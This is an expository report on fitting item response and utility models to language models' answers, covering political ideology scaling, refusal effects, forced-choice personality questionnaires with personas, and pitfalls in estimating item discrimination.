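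In the partial credit model, b_k is the position at which options k − 1 and k are equally likely. Unlike graded response thresholds, these positions can be out of order, which tends to happen when respondents seldom choose an option. If b₂ is below b₁, "disagree" is not the most likely answer at any θ. The paper's formula repeats the minus sign and also conditions on choosing option k − 1 or higher. That condition belongs to a different model, in which respondents move up the options one at a time and may stop at each.

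Before this fit, the researchers recoded the left-leaning items. Their published list includes the statement that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful, which most readers would call right-leaning. If the software allows negative discriminations, a mistake like this has little effect on the trait positions, but it makes the table of item parameters harder to read.

The most discriminating items concern access to state-funded healthcare and whether the free market gives businesses enough reason to serve the greater good. In both families, the original model falls between its left-tuned and right-tuned versions.

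### Do the original models avoid ideology?

Wachter and colleagues infer that off-the-shelf models are much less ideological than earlier studies suggested. ChatGPT clearly avoided taking sides in its replies. Llama refused only slightly more often than it answered, 55 percent to 45 percent.

The ChatGPT figure depends heavily on the format. The four-point scale has no neutral option, so a reply that sets out both sides probably counts as a refusal. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting by Mistral Small still needs validation. Aldahoul and colleagues asked a version of the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one-word answers to 92 survey items. It took a side on 98 percent of them, whether it was told to answer as a US voter or as a language model.

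A second result from Aldahoul and colleagues is more consistent with the refusals. They took 883 political conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and used three other language models to classify the replies. By majority vote, 81 percent were neutral, 13 percent liberal and 6 percent conservative, although the three models' classifications often differed. These older OpenAI models seem to have stayed mostly neutral when they could write freely, and to have shown a political lean when the format required a choice.

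The evidence that the original models are balanced when they do answer is weaker. A model can fall between two deliberately partisan ones and still be well to the left or right of most people. The data are also sparse, since ChatGPT answered only about 8 of the 105 items in an average run. If we treat each answer as a two-option item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the standard error at θ = 0 is 0.47 for eight items, compared with 0.13 for all 105.

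The refusals may also be selective. Suppose a language model would take the left side on 70 of 100 statements and the right side on 30, but declines to answer 60 of the 70 and 20 of the 30. The 20 remaining answers split evenly, so the model looks balanced. An item response model can allow for respondents answering different items. But if refusals depend on what the answer would have been, it cannot correct for them unless the analyst models that dependence. One way is to model refusals and answers together and estimate the correlation between the tendency to refuse and political position, but six language models are far too few for that.

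### Language models beside justices, legislators and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional Bayesian item response model to rulings in Supreme Court cases decided between 2006 and 2026. Their data table has a row for each of 16 justices and 40 language models, and a column for each of 1,749 cases. The researchers gave each language model a description of the case and told it to rule as a justice. They set the direction of the scale by requiring a positive position for Antonin Scalia, a conservative, and a negative one for Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal.

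Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito were at the conservative end and the justices appointed by Democrats at the liberal end. Every language model shown was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, whom the researchers describe as moderate conservatives. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B and GPT 5.4 Mini were nearest the center. Some small models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Calme 3.3 3B, were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson. The plot shows 32 of the 40 models and omits those that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases.

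A central position in this fit need not reflect moderate legal views. A respondent whose answers are unrelated to the ideological divide gets a weighted sum near the middle of the possible range, and so a θ near the middle of the scale, as a consistent moderate would. In a separate calculation, Aldahoul and colleagues scored each vote +1 if it matched the usual vote of the Republican-appointed justices and −1 if it matched that of the Democratic appointees. The median variance across language models was 0.99, which corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45 between the two sides. The researchers suggest that the models' votes scatter because the text of a case seldom makes its ideological direction obvious.

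For Congress, the researchers used W-NOMINATE, an older method that also derives positions from voting patterns. They combined the votes of 1,327 members on 1,221 bills with the votes the language models cast when told to act as members of the House. On the main, partisan dimension, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. The second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights, is hard to interpret because the paper describes its positive end as conservative and places most language models above the Republicans on it, yet calls the models liberal.

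The comparison with voters uses 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most across respondents, gave each person and model a score. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3. All the models had negative scores, and GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

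The survey answers are less scattered than the court votes. With conservative answers coded +1 and liberal ones −1, the average variance for language models was 0.60, equivalent to a split of about 82 to 18. The median voter's variance was 0.79, or about 73 to 27. A liberal position on the survey scale therefore describes most of a typical model's answers. Still, the main component accounts for only 32 percent of the variation in answers, and a single score does not show differences between issues. Mistral Large, for instance, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing.

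Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three models with their earlier "base" versions, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. Most of the base versions scored near the political center, while all three chatbot versions scored close to strong Democrats. However, the base versions gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which would put them near the center whatever the cause. The researchers had to drop a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. Such a model would look perfectly moderate when its answers were averaged over both orders of the options.

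### Rankings that change with the role

The order of the language models changes across the three comparisons. The table shows some of the models that Aldahoul and colleagues single out. A dash means that they do not name the model as being at either end of that comparison.

| Model | As a legislator | As a justice | As a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 Turbo | among the most conservative | among the nearest to the center | among the most liberal |
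| Nemotron 3 120B | – | among the nearest to the center | among the most liberal |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | among the most liberal | – | among the most conservative |
| Calme 3.3 3B | among the most liberal | among the most liberal | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | among the most liberal | among the most liberal | – |

These reversals do not show that the role itself changes a model's politics, because the items, the human comparison group and the statistical method also change. Some positions may also reflect the layout of the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the answer options for bills, Llama 3.2 1B's votes agreed with each other no better than chance, so its place among the most liberal legislators is weak evidence of its politics.

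To test the effect of the role more directly, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the models the survey items again under different instructions. They measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. Rewording the voter role gave an average kappa of 0.77, dropping the role gave 0.72, and asking for an answer "as an LLM" gave 0.62. They conclude that the role-play wording does not produce the political pattern.

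Those averages cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the items under every instruction. Including the models that often declined lowers them to 0.67, 0.62 and 0.53. GLM 5 Turbo is an extreme case, as it never took a side on the same item both with the voter role and without any role. Its position among the most liberal "voters" is therefore weak evidence of how it answers a plain question.

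A model's political position can shift even when kappa is 0.7. For a model that supports half of the 92 proposals, that kappa means about 14 answers changed. If all 14 moved in the conservative direction, the model's share of conservative answers would rise by 15 percentage points. Unlike an agreement statistic, a comparison of trait positions under the different instructions would show whether the changes cancel out.

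### Who sets the item parameters?

Calibration estimates each item's discrimination and difficulty. Aldahoul and colleagues also fitted a two-parameter model to the answers of 60,000 people and 41 language models on the 46 survey items. The language models are less than 0.1 percent of the respondents, so people's answers determine the item parameters almost entirely. A language model's θ is therefore the position at which a person would be most likely to give the same answers. Wachter and colleagues had no human respondents, so their discriminations show which items separate their six models, especially the left-tuned from the right-tuned versions.

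Using item parameters from people rather than from language models can reverse a result. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 items, all with b = 0. For people, the first ten items have a = 2 and the other ten have a = 0.5, and these values are swapped for language models. A language model agrees with eight of the first ten items and two of the other ten. Its most likely θ is 0.45 with the human parameters and −0.45 with the language-model parameters.

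Calibrating the items on human answers puts a model on a scale that readers can interpret, for example near the average strong Democrat. But the analyst must assume that the items work the same way for language models as for people. The calculation will return a θ even when no person would answer as the model does. Human calibration can also hide differences between models, because an item that divides models sharply has little effect on θ if it does not divide people along the scale.

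Calibrating the items on language models' answers captures how those models differ, but the resulting scale is no longer tied to people's answers. Wachter and colleagues propose keeping their item parameters fixed and using them to score new models, so that the scale would not change each time a model is added. The scores would still measure how closely a model resembles their left-tuned and right-tuned versions, and they acknowledge that the choice of these baselines strongly affects the results.

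In the Supreme Court fit, the justices set the direction of the scale, but the language models supply most of the answers used to estimate the item parameters. At most nine justices vote on a case, while up to 40 language models answer it, and 305 of the 1,749 cases have no individual justices' votes. This may help explain why some language models came out further left than any justice, even though most language models agreed about equally often with both groups of justices. It may also help explain why Kennedy, long known as the Court's swing vote, came out to the right of Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. The researchers could check this by estimating the item parameters from the justices' votes alone and then using them to score the language models.

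### A fit checked against votes in Congress

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, took a different approach, testing the statistical method on human votes before applying it to language models. The method is a two-parameter model with two dimensions, in which the chance of a yes depends on

θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ − b

A two-dimensional model gives each respondent two positions and each item two discriminations, then multiplies each position by the matching discrimination and adds the products. Rotating all the positions and discriminations by the same angle leaves this sum unchanged, so the answers alone cannot determine the axes. Kabir tried several solutions on legislators' votes. Fixing a liberal at −2 and a conservative at 2 made the first dimension stable but left the second uncertain. Adding a third legislator, at 0 on the first dimension and 2 on the second, made both stable.

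The benchmark was DW-NOMINATE, the standard set of positions that political scientists derive from votes in Congress. *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, Kabir's project page, reports a correlation of 0.98 with it on the main dimension. It also reports that the choice of prior strongly affected how well the model recovered the correlations among discriminations. The 0.98 correlation shows that the program can recover a known ordering of legislators from their votes, but not that the same dimension explains the answers of language models, which responded to 126 statements that no legislator had answered.

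Those respondents were Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B under nine prompts, which combined a liberal, conservative or unspecified persona with liberal arguments, conservative arguments or none. In a factor analysis of Gemma's answers, one factor explained 58 percent of the variance, and eight factors together explained all of it. Eight factors are always enough to explain all the variance in a table with nine rows. The large factor is hardly surprising either, since the prompts supplied a liberal and a conservative persona.

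Kabir coded refusals as missing. The item response model covers only yes and no answers, so a refusal has no direct effect on θ. Llama often refused when told to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues. Estimated positions varied most under conservative personas or arguments, which Kabir takes as a sign that the language models' internal representations of conservative views are unstable. But at least for Llama, the missing answers alone would make the estimates less certain.

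Kabir argues that refusals, usually attributed to safety training, can also come from a lack of ability. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Gemma, which seldom refused, activated on average 7.3 times as many features per statement as Llama. Switching off 71 political features in Gemma sharply increased its refusals on most topics.

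The experiment shows that damage to a model's internal representations can lead to refusals. Switching off 71 unrelated features would help show whether the political content of the features matters. The result also doesn't establish why an undamaged Llama refuses, since safety training could produce the same behavior. If both causes operate, a single refusal scale like the one Wachter and colleagues fitted would give the same position to a model trained to refuse to argue a conservative case and a model unable to argue one.

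## How are rating scales and forced choices modelled with personas as respondents?

Kabir could check a political item response model against legislators whose positions were already known. For personality, researchers can write a persona with a known profile, have the language model play it, and test whether a questionnaire recovers that profile. They can also tell the model to make the persona look good and see how far the recovered profile moves. Making the persona look good is easy on a rating scale, because a respondent can call every attractive statement very accurate. A forced choice between two equally attractive statements removes that option, but the answers need a different scoring model.

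### Why counting choices fails

Suppose each item pairs statements about two different traits, and the respondent picks the statement that fits better. The traditional score gives one point to the trait the chosen statement is about. Every respondent's points add up to the same total, so one trait's score can rise only if another's falls. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, describe the damage. Nobody can score high on everything, or low on everything. A group of scientists may get a low score for aesthetic interests only because theoretical interests took most of the points, which does not make them less aesthetic than other people. The correlations between traits also become meaningless. The total is the same for everybody, so its variance is zero, and the variances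 and covariances of the separate scores must sum to zero. With k traits of equal variance, the average correlation between them has to be

−1 / (k − 1)

whatever the traits are really like. That is −0.5 for three traits and −0.25 for five. Correlations with outside measures suffer too. If one trait's score rises with job performance, some other trait's score has to fall with it.

### The Thurstonian item response model

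Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, from 1927, describes the choice itself. Each statement has a utility for the respondent, which in a personality questionnaire means how well the statement seems to fit, and the respondent picks the statement with the higher utility. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares combined this idea with trait positions in an earlier paper, *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires* (2011). In their Thurstonian IRT model, the utility of a statement is

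u = μ + λθ + ε

Here μ is the statement's average utility across respondents, θ is the respondent's position on the trait the statement measures, and ε is random noise with variance ψ². The loading λ says how strongly the utility depends on the trait, so it plays the part of discrimination. It is negative for a reverse-worded statement. If statement 1 measures conscientiousness (θ_c) and statement 2 measures extraversion (θ_e), the probability of choosing statement 1 is

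P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁θ_c − λ₂θ_e) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

In an example with invented loadings, "Make plans and stick to them" has a loading of 0.9 on conscientiousness, and "Cheer people up" has a loading of 0.6 on extraversion. The average utilities are equal and both noise variances are 0.5, so the denominator is 1. Persona P is one unit above average on both traits, and persona Q is one unit below on both. The expression in brackets is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for P and −0.3 for Q.

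| Persona | θ_c | θ_e | Chooses "make plans" over "cheer people up" | Chooses "make plans" over "keep others at a distance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Q | −1 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Over twelve pairs like the first, P would choose the extraversion statement 4.6 times on average and Q 7.4 times. Counting choices would rank Q as more extraverted, although Q is two units lower on extraversion. The model avoids this error because, in the model, each choice depends on the difference between two utilities rather than on a single trait.

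The last column replaces the second statement with "Keep others at a distance", whose loading is −0.6. The two terms now add up to 1.5 for P and −1.5 for Q, so the pair separates the personas sharply. Pairs with loadings of the same sign mostly measure the difference between two traits, while pairs with opposite signs measure their sum. A questionnaire needs both kinds to locate a respondent on each trait.

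But pairs with opposite signs are usually easy to fake. Sticking to plans sounds much better than keeping others at a distance, so a respondent who wants to impress will choose it regardless of personality. In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) simulated questionnaires with only same-sign pairs. Thurstonian scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits, and they were not reliable enough in most conditions resembling practical use.

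### Ratings and matched pairs from nine language models

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested both formats on nine language models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They measured the Big Five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience.

The respondents were the same 50 invented personas for every language model. The researchers randomly drew five target positions for each persona, using correlations between traits like those in human data. They converted each position into a sentence of adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to convey its strength. They then prompted the model to answer as the persona would. In one version of the instructions they asked for honest answers, and in another for answers that would give a really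 good impression.

The 60 statements came from a public-domain inventory. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every statement in the full pool 30 times, on a scale from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Their average ratings correlated at 0.993. On a separate sample of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human norms. An optimization program then matched statements of similar desirability into 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair came from different traits, and their ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. One pair is "Make plans and stick to them" (8.75) and "Cheer people up" (8.68).

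In the rating format, the model judged each statement on a seven-point scale of accuracy. In the paired format, it said on a seven-point scale which of two statements was more accurate, and by how much. Okada and colleagues scored the ratings with the graded response model, giving each statement one trait and a negative discrimination if it was reverse-worded. For the pairs they used a graded, logistic version of the Thurstonian model. Its signal is the difference between the right and left statements,

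s = (a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L) / √2

where a_R and a_L are the discriminations of the two statements and θ_R and θ_L are the respondent's positions on the two traits. The √2 keeps the signal on a similar scale to that of a single rating. Six ordered thresholds, specific to the pair, turn the signal into seven options, as in the graded response model. The thresholds absorb any difference in the statements' average utilities. Each format had a single fit, with a row for every combination of language model, persona and instruction, 900 in all. Honest and flattering answers therefore share one scale.

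The researchers measured faking by subtracting a persona's honest position from its fake-good position, with the sign reversed for neuroticism. They divided the average shift across the 50 personas by the standard deviation of those shifts, which gives an effect size called d_z. Nine language models and five traits give 45 such values per format. In the rating format, all 45 were in the desirable direction and consistently large, comparable to those in studies that instruct people to fake. In the paired format, the shifts were much smaller and often near zero, although some language models still shifted noticeably.

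Okada and colleagues measured how well each format recovered the personas by correlating the target positions with the estimates from honest answers. The correlations were often lower for pairs than for ratings. Most of those for pairs were still above 0.5, which they consider acceptable, and some exceeded 0.7, which they consider strong. The trade-off differed between language models, and larger models had no consistent advantage.

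### How much of the improvement is built into the pairs?

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because each respondent gave 60 ratings but only 30 paired judgments. Fewer answers make the estimated positions noisier, which hurts recovery. The noise also makes faking look smaller, because d_z is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, and noise increases that standard deviation. Suppose the true shifts average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If every estimated position has a random error of 0.3, d_z is 0.5 / √(0.09 + 0.18), or 0.96. If the error is 0.6, d_z falls to 0.56, although the true shifts are the same. Noise of this size could explain part of the improvement, but is unlikely to explain a fall from large effects to almost none.

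An estimate near zero could also reflect a modest shift. With 50 personas, the 95 percent interval around a small d_z extends about 0.28 in each direction. Okada and colleagues treat values up to 0.2 as negligible, but an estimate of 0.1 would be compatible with a shift as large as about 0.38.

The composition of the pairs is a more serious limitation. The optimization required at least 40 percent of the pairs to combine a forward-worded with a reverse-worded statement, and 12 of the 30 do. But all 12 involve neuroticism, the one trait whose low end is desirable. Renaming it emotional stability and reversing its scale makes every pair in the inventory a same-sign pair. Schulte and colleagues had warned that reversing a trait like this only relocates the problem. This outcome is hard to avoid when pairs are matched for desirability, because two equally desirable statements usually describe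 the desirable ends of their traits.

The pairs are therefore nearly insensitive to a persona that shifts in the desirable direction on every trait at once. If all five traits shift by δ, the signal of a pair changes only by the difference between its two discriminations times δ/√2. With discriminations of 0.9 and 0.6 and δ = 1, that is 0.21, whereas the signals of the two separate ratings change by 0.9 and 0.6. With equal discriminations, the signal does not change at all. The small shifts in the paired format thus show that the shape of a persona's profile stays similar under the instruction to fake, but they are weak evidence that its overall level does.

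Because matched pairs reveal little about the average level of a persona's traits, they also limit how accurately those traits can be recovered. If the pairs perfectly revealed every difference between a persona's five traits but nothing about their average after reversing neuroticism, the estimated positions would correlate at about 0.74 with the targets, given the correlations from which Okada and colleagues generated the personas. The true ceiling is somewhat higher because unequal discriminations provide some information about the average. Doubling the number of pairs would reduce noise but not remove the ceiling. Comparing the formats with equal numbers of answers, as the researchers propose, would be fairer, but measuring the overall level of a profile would require unmatched pairs, which are open to faking.

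Okada and colleagues list other limits. They tested one inventory, their personas are simpler than real people, and their human comparison comes from a meta-analysis of varied questionnaires, few of which used the same design. They also treated each persona under each instruction as a separate respondent, although the 900 rows contain only 50 distinct profiles. The d_z values account for the pairing of honest and fake-good answers because they use the shift within each persona, but the item parameters ignore this pairing. A multilevel model could represent the persona, the language model and the instruction separately.

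The shifts also measure how much a language model follows an explicit request. If the model already flatters its persona when told to be honest, the flattery is present in both conditions and the subtraction removes it.

### Utilities for options instead of positions for respondents

Many studies of language models' preferences also ask for choices between two texts and also cite Thurstone, but they estimate something else. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. For each language model separately, they fitted

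P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where μ_x is the average utility of outcome x and σ_x² is its variance. The outcomes have positions in this model, and the respondent has none. The Bradley–Terry model, another standard method for paired comparisons, has the same structure with a logistic curve:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_x − u_y)))

This is the one-parameter model from the start of the report, with the utility of a second option in place of the respondent's position. Andrich (1978) explained the connection in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*. If a generous mood raises the utility of both options equally, the choice probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference. The respondent's position θ cancels in a similar way when the one-parameter model is applied to separate agree-or-disagree answers. Among respondents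 who agree with exactly one of two statements, i and j, the probability that it is i is 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_j − b_i))). For difficulties of −1 and 1, 88 percent of these respondents agree with the milder statement, wherever they stand on the scale.

Andrich's result concerns the positions of statements on one shared trait, but the Thurstonian IRT model uses statements about different traits to locate respondents, and θ stays in the equation. With only one respondent, it becomes a utility model. If μ is 0 for both statements in the earlier example, persona P has average utilities of 0.9 for "make plans" and 0.6 for "cheer people up", and Q has −0.9 and −0.6. A utility model fitted to P's choices alone would recover the gap of 0.3 between the two statements, but could not separate the effect of P's traits from the statements' appeal to everybody. The models also coincide for a group of respondents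 who all have the same positions on the relevant traits.

Even then, to rank 500 outcomes, a researcher must compare each with several others, so that chains of comparisons link them all. In the inventory by Okada and colleagues, every statement appears in only one pair. These pairs are enough to locate personas, but they cannot be used to rank the 60 statements for any respondent, because no comparisons link one pair to another.

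A utility fit can show whether a language model favors one outcome over another and how consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices contained fewer cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The probability of a cycle was below 1 percent for the largest. They interpret the good fit of the utilities as evidence of a coherent value system.

A good fit is less impressive when the options fall into a few easily ranked groups. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, put every pair of 144 teaching scenarios to GPT-5.1 ten times, and the fitted utilities predicted the preferred scenario in 92.79 percent of pairs. However, a third of the scenarios embody a teaching principle, a third are neutral and a third contradict one. A model that ranked these three groups in that order, but had no preferences within them, would settle 67 percent of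 the pairs, and guessing the rest would bring the accuracy to about 84 percent. The fit suggests that GPT-5.1's preferences are more ordered than this, but the 92.79 percent figure alone overstates how much.

Choices embedded in ordinary requests can be less orderly. In an interim write-up, a researcher who signs as Tim fitted Bradley–Terry models to language models' responses to user requests that set two values against each other, covering 3,302 values in total. The fitted utilities predicted the winning value in unseen requests 88.1 percent of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4 percent for o4-mini, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a small follow-up with four models, the utilities also predicted better than chance which value would prevail in longer conversations.

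Utilities can also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five language models to choose between 50 outcomes, both in a plain question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the categories held, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47 between contexts. A single utility fit therefore describes the model's choices in one setting. If utilities shift together across settings, an analyst could treat each setting as a respondent and add a trait to explain the shifts, as in the Thurstonian IRT model.

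Utilities also do not necessarily predict effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted unseen choices with over 85 percent accuracy in all 28 combinations of language model and subject area. The researchers then promised the models either a preferred or a less preferred outcome if their work won a competition. The paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behavior.

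Neither kind of model can measure an absolute level of liking from choices alone. The zero of the utilities is as arbitrary as the zero of a trait scale, so a respondent who likes every outcome and one who dislikes them all can have identical fits. The utility fit is enough to show which of two scenarios GPT-5.1 prefers, but comparing its support for humanistic teaching with that of other language models would require answers from those models and a trait that connects them.

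### What recovering a persona shows about default answers

Okada and colleagues did not collect default answers, which are those a model gives without a persona. Even their honest condition asks the model to answer honestly as the described person. They interpret their scores as response tendencies under standardized prompts, not as evidence of human-like dispositions.

Recovering the planted profiles is a useful check on the method. It shows that the language model connected the adjectives in the description to the statements in the questionnaire, used the answer scale in an orderly way, and gave answers with enough information for the scoring model to recover the profiles. If recovery had failed, there would be little reason to trust the same questionnaire with subtler differences. But recovery does not show that the language model has a default personality, because a short program without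 one could look up the adjectives and return matching ratings, and the profiles would be recovered perfectly.

The correlation between targets and estimates also ignores any constant error. Suppose a language model plays every persona as one unit more agreeable than described. All 50 estimates rise by one, but the correlation stays the same. A tendency that appears across all personas is the most plausible sign of the model's default in such data, and the correlation does not detect it.

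The evidence on default answers is much less encouraging. Meyer and colleagues profiled each language model twice, once using only forward-worded items and once using only reverse-worded items. They treat half the gap between the two profiles as the model's bias toward one end of the answer scale. The mean bias was 0.09 for the average human profile, 0.23 for ten proprietary models (including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) and 0.48 for models with downloadable weights. So companies whose models can play a described personality also produce models whose own apparent personality depends on how the items are worded. The comparison between persona and default answers is indirect because the two studies used different model versions and questionnaires, and Meyer and colleagues covered risk-taking as well as personality.

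Adding personas can make such a bias look smaller without reducing it. Meyer and colleagues calculate the share of variation due to bias as σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²), where σ_b² is the variance of the bias between respondents and σ_θ² is the variance of the trait. Suppose the bias has variance 0.6 across several language models and their default trait positions have variance 0.1. Bias then accounts for 86 percent of the variation. Adding personas that raise the trait variance to 1.8 lowers the share to 25 percent, although every language model is as biased as before.

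Forced choice removes a general tendency to give high ratings, so it may suit default answers better. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (2025) compared the two formats on six language models and found that forced choice separated the models more clearly and depended less on temperature. A consistent preference for the left-hand option would also separate models unless the researcher balances the positions, so clearer separation alone does not establish a trait.

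Okada and colleagues could extend their design to default answers by having each language model also complete the questionnaire without a persona. These answers would be scored on the same scale as the personas' answers, assuming that each statement relates to the trait in the same way with and without a persona. The researchers could then use the matched pairs to tell whether a model's default profile is, for example, more conscientious than extraverted. To estimate the profile's overall level, they would have to rely mainly on the ratings, the format that shifted in all 45 comparisons.

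## What does item discrimination measure when the respondents are language models?

Scoring a model's default answers on a scale built from personas assumes that each statement has the same discrimination with and without a persona. There is little reason to expect this, because the fitting program doesn't use the statement's wording. It estimates discrimination from how answers to one statement covary with answers to the others across respondents, so the estimate depends on both the statement and the set of respondents.

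### Discrimination comes from covariance

Three items are enough to show the dependence. The normal-distribution version of the two-parameter model supposes a continuous leaning behind each yes-or-no answer, and the respondent agrees when the leaning passes a threshold. An analyst can estimate the correlation r between the leanings behind two items from the table of answers. Under local independence, r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, where the loading λ of an item is the correlation between its leaning and the trait. Three correlations therefore determine three loadings, for example

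λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃

and each loading converts to a discrimination through a = 1.7λ / √(1 − λ²). The table applies these formulas to two invented sets of respondents.

| Respondents | r₁₂ | r₁₃ | r₂₃ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The two sets differ only in the correlation between items 1 and 2. Item 3 still goes from the least discriminating to the most, although its correlations with the other two items are the same in both sets. In the first set the trait is mainly what items 1 and 2 have in common, and in the second it is closer to whatever item 3 measures. A change in the correlations between answers can therefore reverse the order of the discriminations, whereas a change in the spread of the respondents would only have rescaled all three.

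*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* compared demographic personas played by 28 language models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 attitude items. Answers to different items were much more strongly correlated among the personas than among people. Holding the demographic traits constant weakened the correlations far more for the personas, so much of the extra correlation came from the descriptions in the prompts. When the respondents are personas, steep discriminations therefore partly reflect how strongly the models associate traits such as age and region with a whole set of opinions.

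If every respondent gives the same answer to an item, that answer can't covary with anything. Suppose every language model agrees that it is wrong to torture animals for fun. The likelihood keeps increasing as the item's difficulty is lowered and gives no information about its slope, so whatever discrimination the program reports comes from the priors. The value can still be important to the models, and all the developers may have trained it in firmly. An analyst who shortens a questionnaire by keeping the most discriminating items would drop this one, which is sensible for ranking models but not for finding out what they have in common.

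### Answers that flip at one point

The opposite case is an item that divides the respondents perfectly. Suppose six language models have trait positions −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The lower three disagree with an item and the upper three agree. With b fixed at 0, the probability of these six answers is 0.14 if a = 1, 0.38 if a = 2, 0.84 if a = 5 and 0.99 if a = 10. The probability keeps rising toward 1 as a increases, so no finite discrimination maximizes it.

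Statisticians call this problem separation when it occurs in logistic regression. *Using Exact Tests from Algebraic Statistics in Sparse Multi-way Analyses* (2023) cites a 1984 theorem by Albert and Anderson that no maximum likelihood estimate exists under separation. *A Definition of a Heywood Case in Item Response Theory* describes the corresponding item in a two-parameter model. The item's curve becomes a step, and its information becomes infinite at the step and zero everywhere else.

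Programs still print a number, but it depends on the prior, an upper bound or where the search stopped. A common prior for discriminations is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero. For the six answers above, the most probable value of a depends almost entirely on how wide that prior is.

| Scale of the half-normal prior | Most probable a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
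| 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.8 |

If the two models nearest the middle exchanged answers, the discrimination estimated from the data alone would be moderate, at about 1.5, instead of having no upper limit.

In a real fit the program also has to estimate the trait positions and difficulties, but steep items cause the same problem. *A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) reports that once a curve is steep, increasing the discrimination *a* further hardly changes the fit, and the estimate drifts unless the analyst constrains it. In a small human sample with many nearly perfect response patterns, *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* reports an average discrimination of 1.52 with a fixed prior and 1.29 with a prior whose width the program estimated from the data. The nearly perfect patterns had probably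 inflated the higher figure.

Language models are especially likely to produce clean flips because researchers often set the temperature to zero or reduce many samples to a single yes or no, and rarely have enough models for several to fall near an item's difficulty. Even at a temperature of 1, persona answers can be too orderly. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b play 1,300 Korean personas and rate each persona's digital skills on 14 items, with a separate request for each item. They scored the ratings using one-parameter item parameters from 6,245 Korean adults. On 12 of the 14 items, the personas' answers were clearly more predictable than the one-parameter model implies. Steeper item curves would produce this result, although a one-parameter model cannot show them directly.

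When Song and Hong estimated item parameters from the personas' answers alone, the model for computer skills did not converge. The estimated thresholds for mobile devices were −14.7, 3.8 and 10.9, compared with −2.25, −0.72 and 2.97 for people. The personas chose the lowest option in only 27 of 9,100 answers about mobile devices, too few to locate the first threshold.

An inflated discrimination also makes trait estimates look more precise than they are. At θ = b, an item with a = 1.2 has information 0.36, which by itself would give a standard error of 1.7, while an item with a = 10 has information 25, which would give a standard error of 0.2. A single item that flips cleanly could therefore appear to locate a language model more precisely than a long questionnaire, although it shows only which side of the flip the model is on.

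### Checks worth reporting

A report should first publish how many respondents agreed with the item and whether the trait positions of those who agreed and those who disagreed overlap. If they don't overlap, "steep" describes the item better than any number. For other items, refitting the model with a narrower and a wider prior shows which discriminations depend on the choice of prior.

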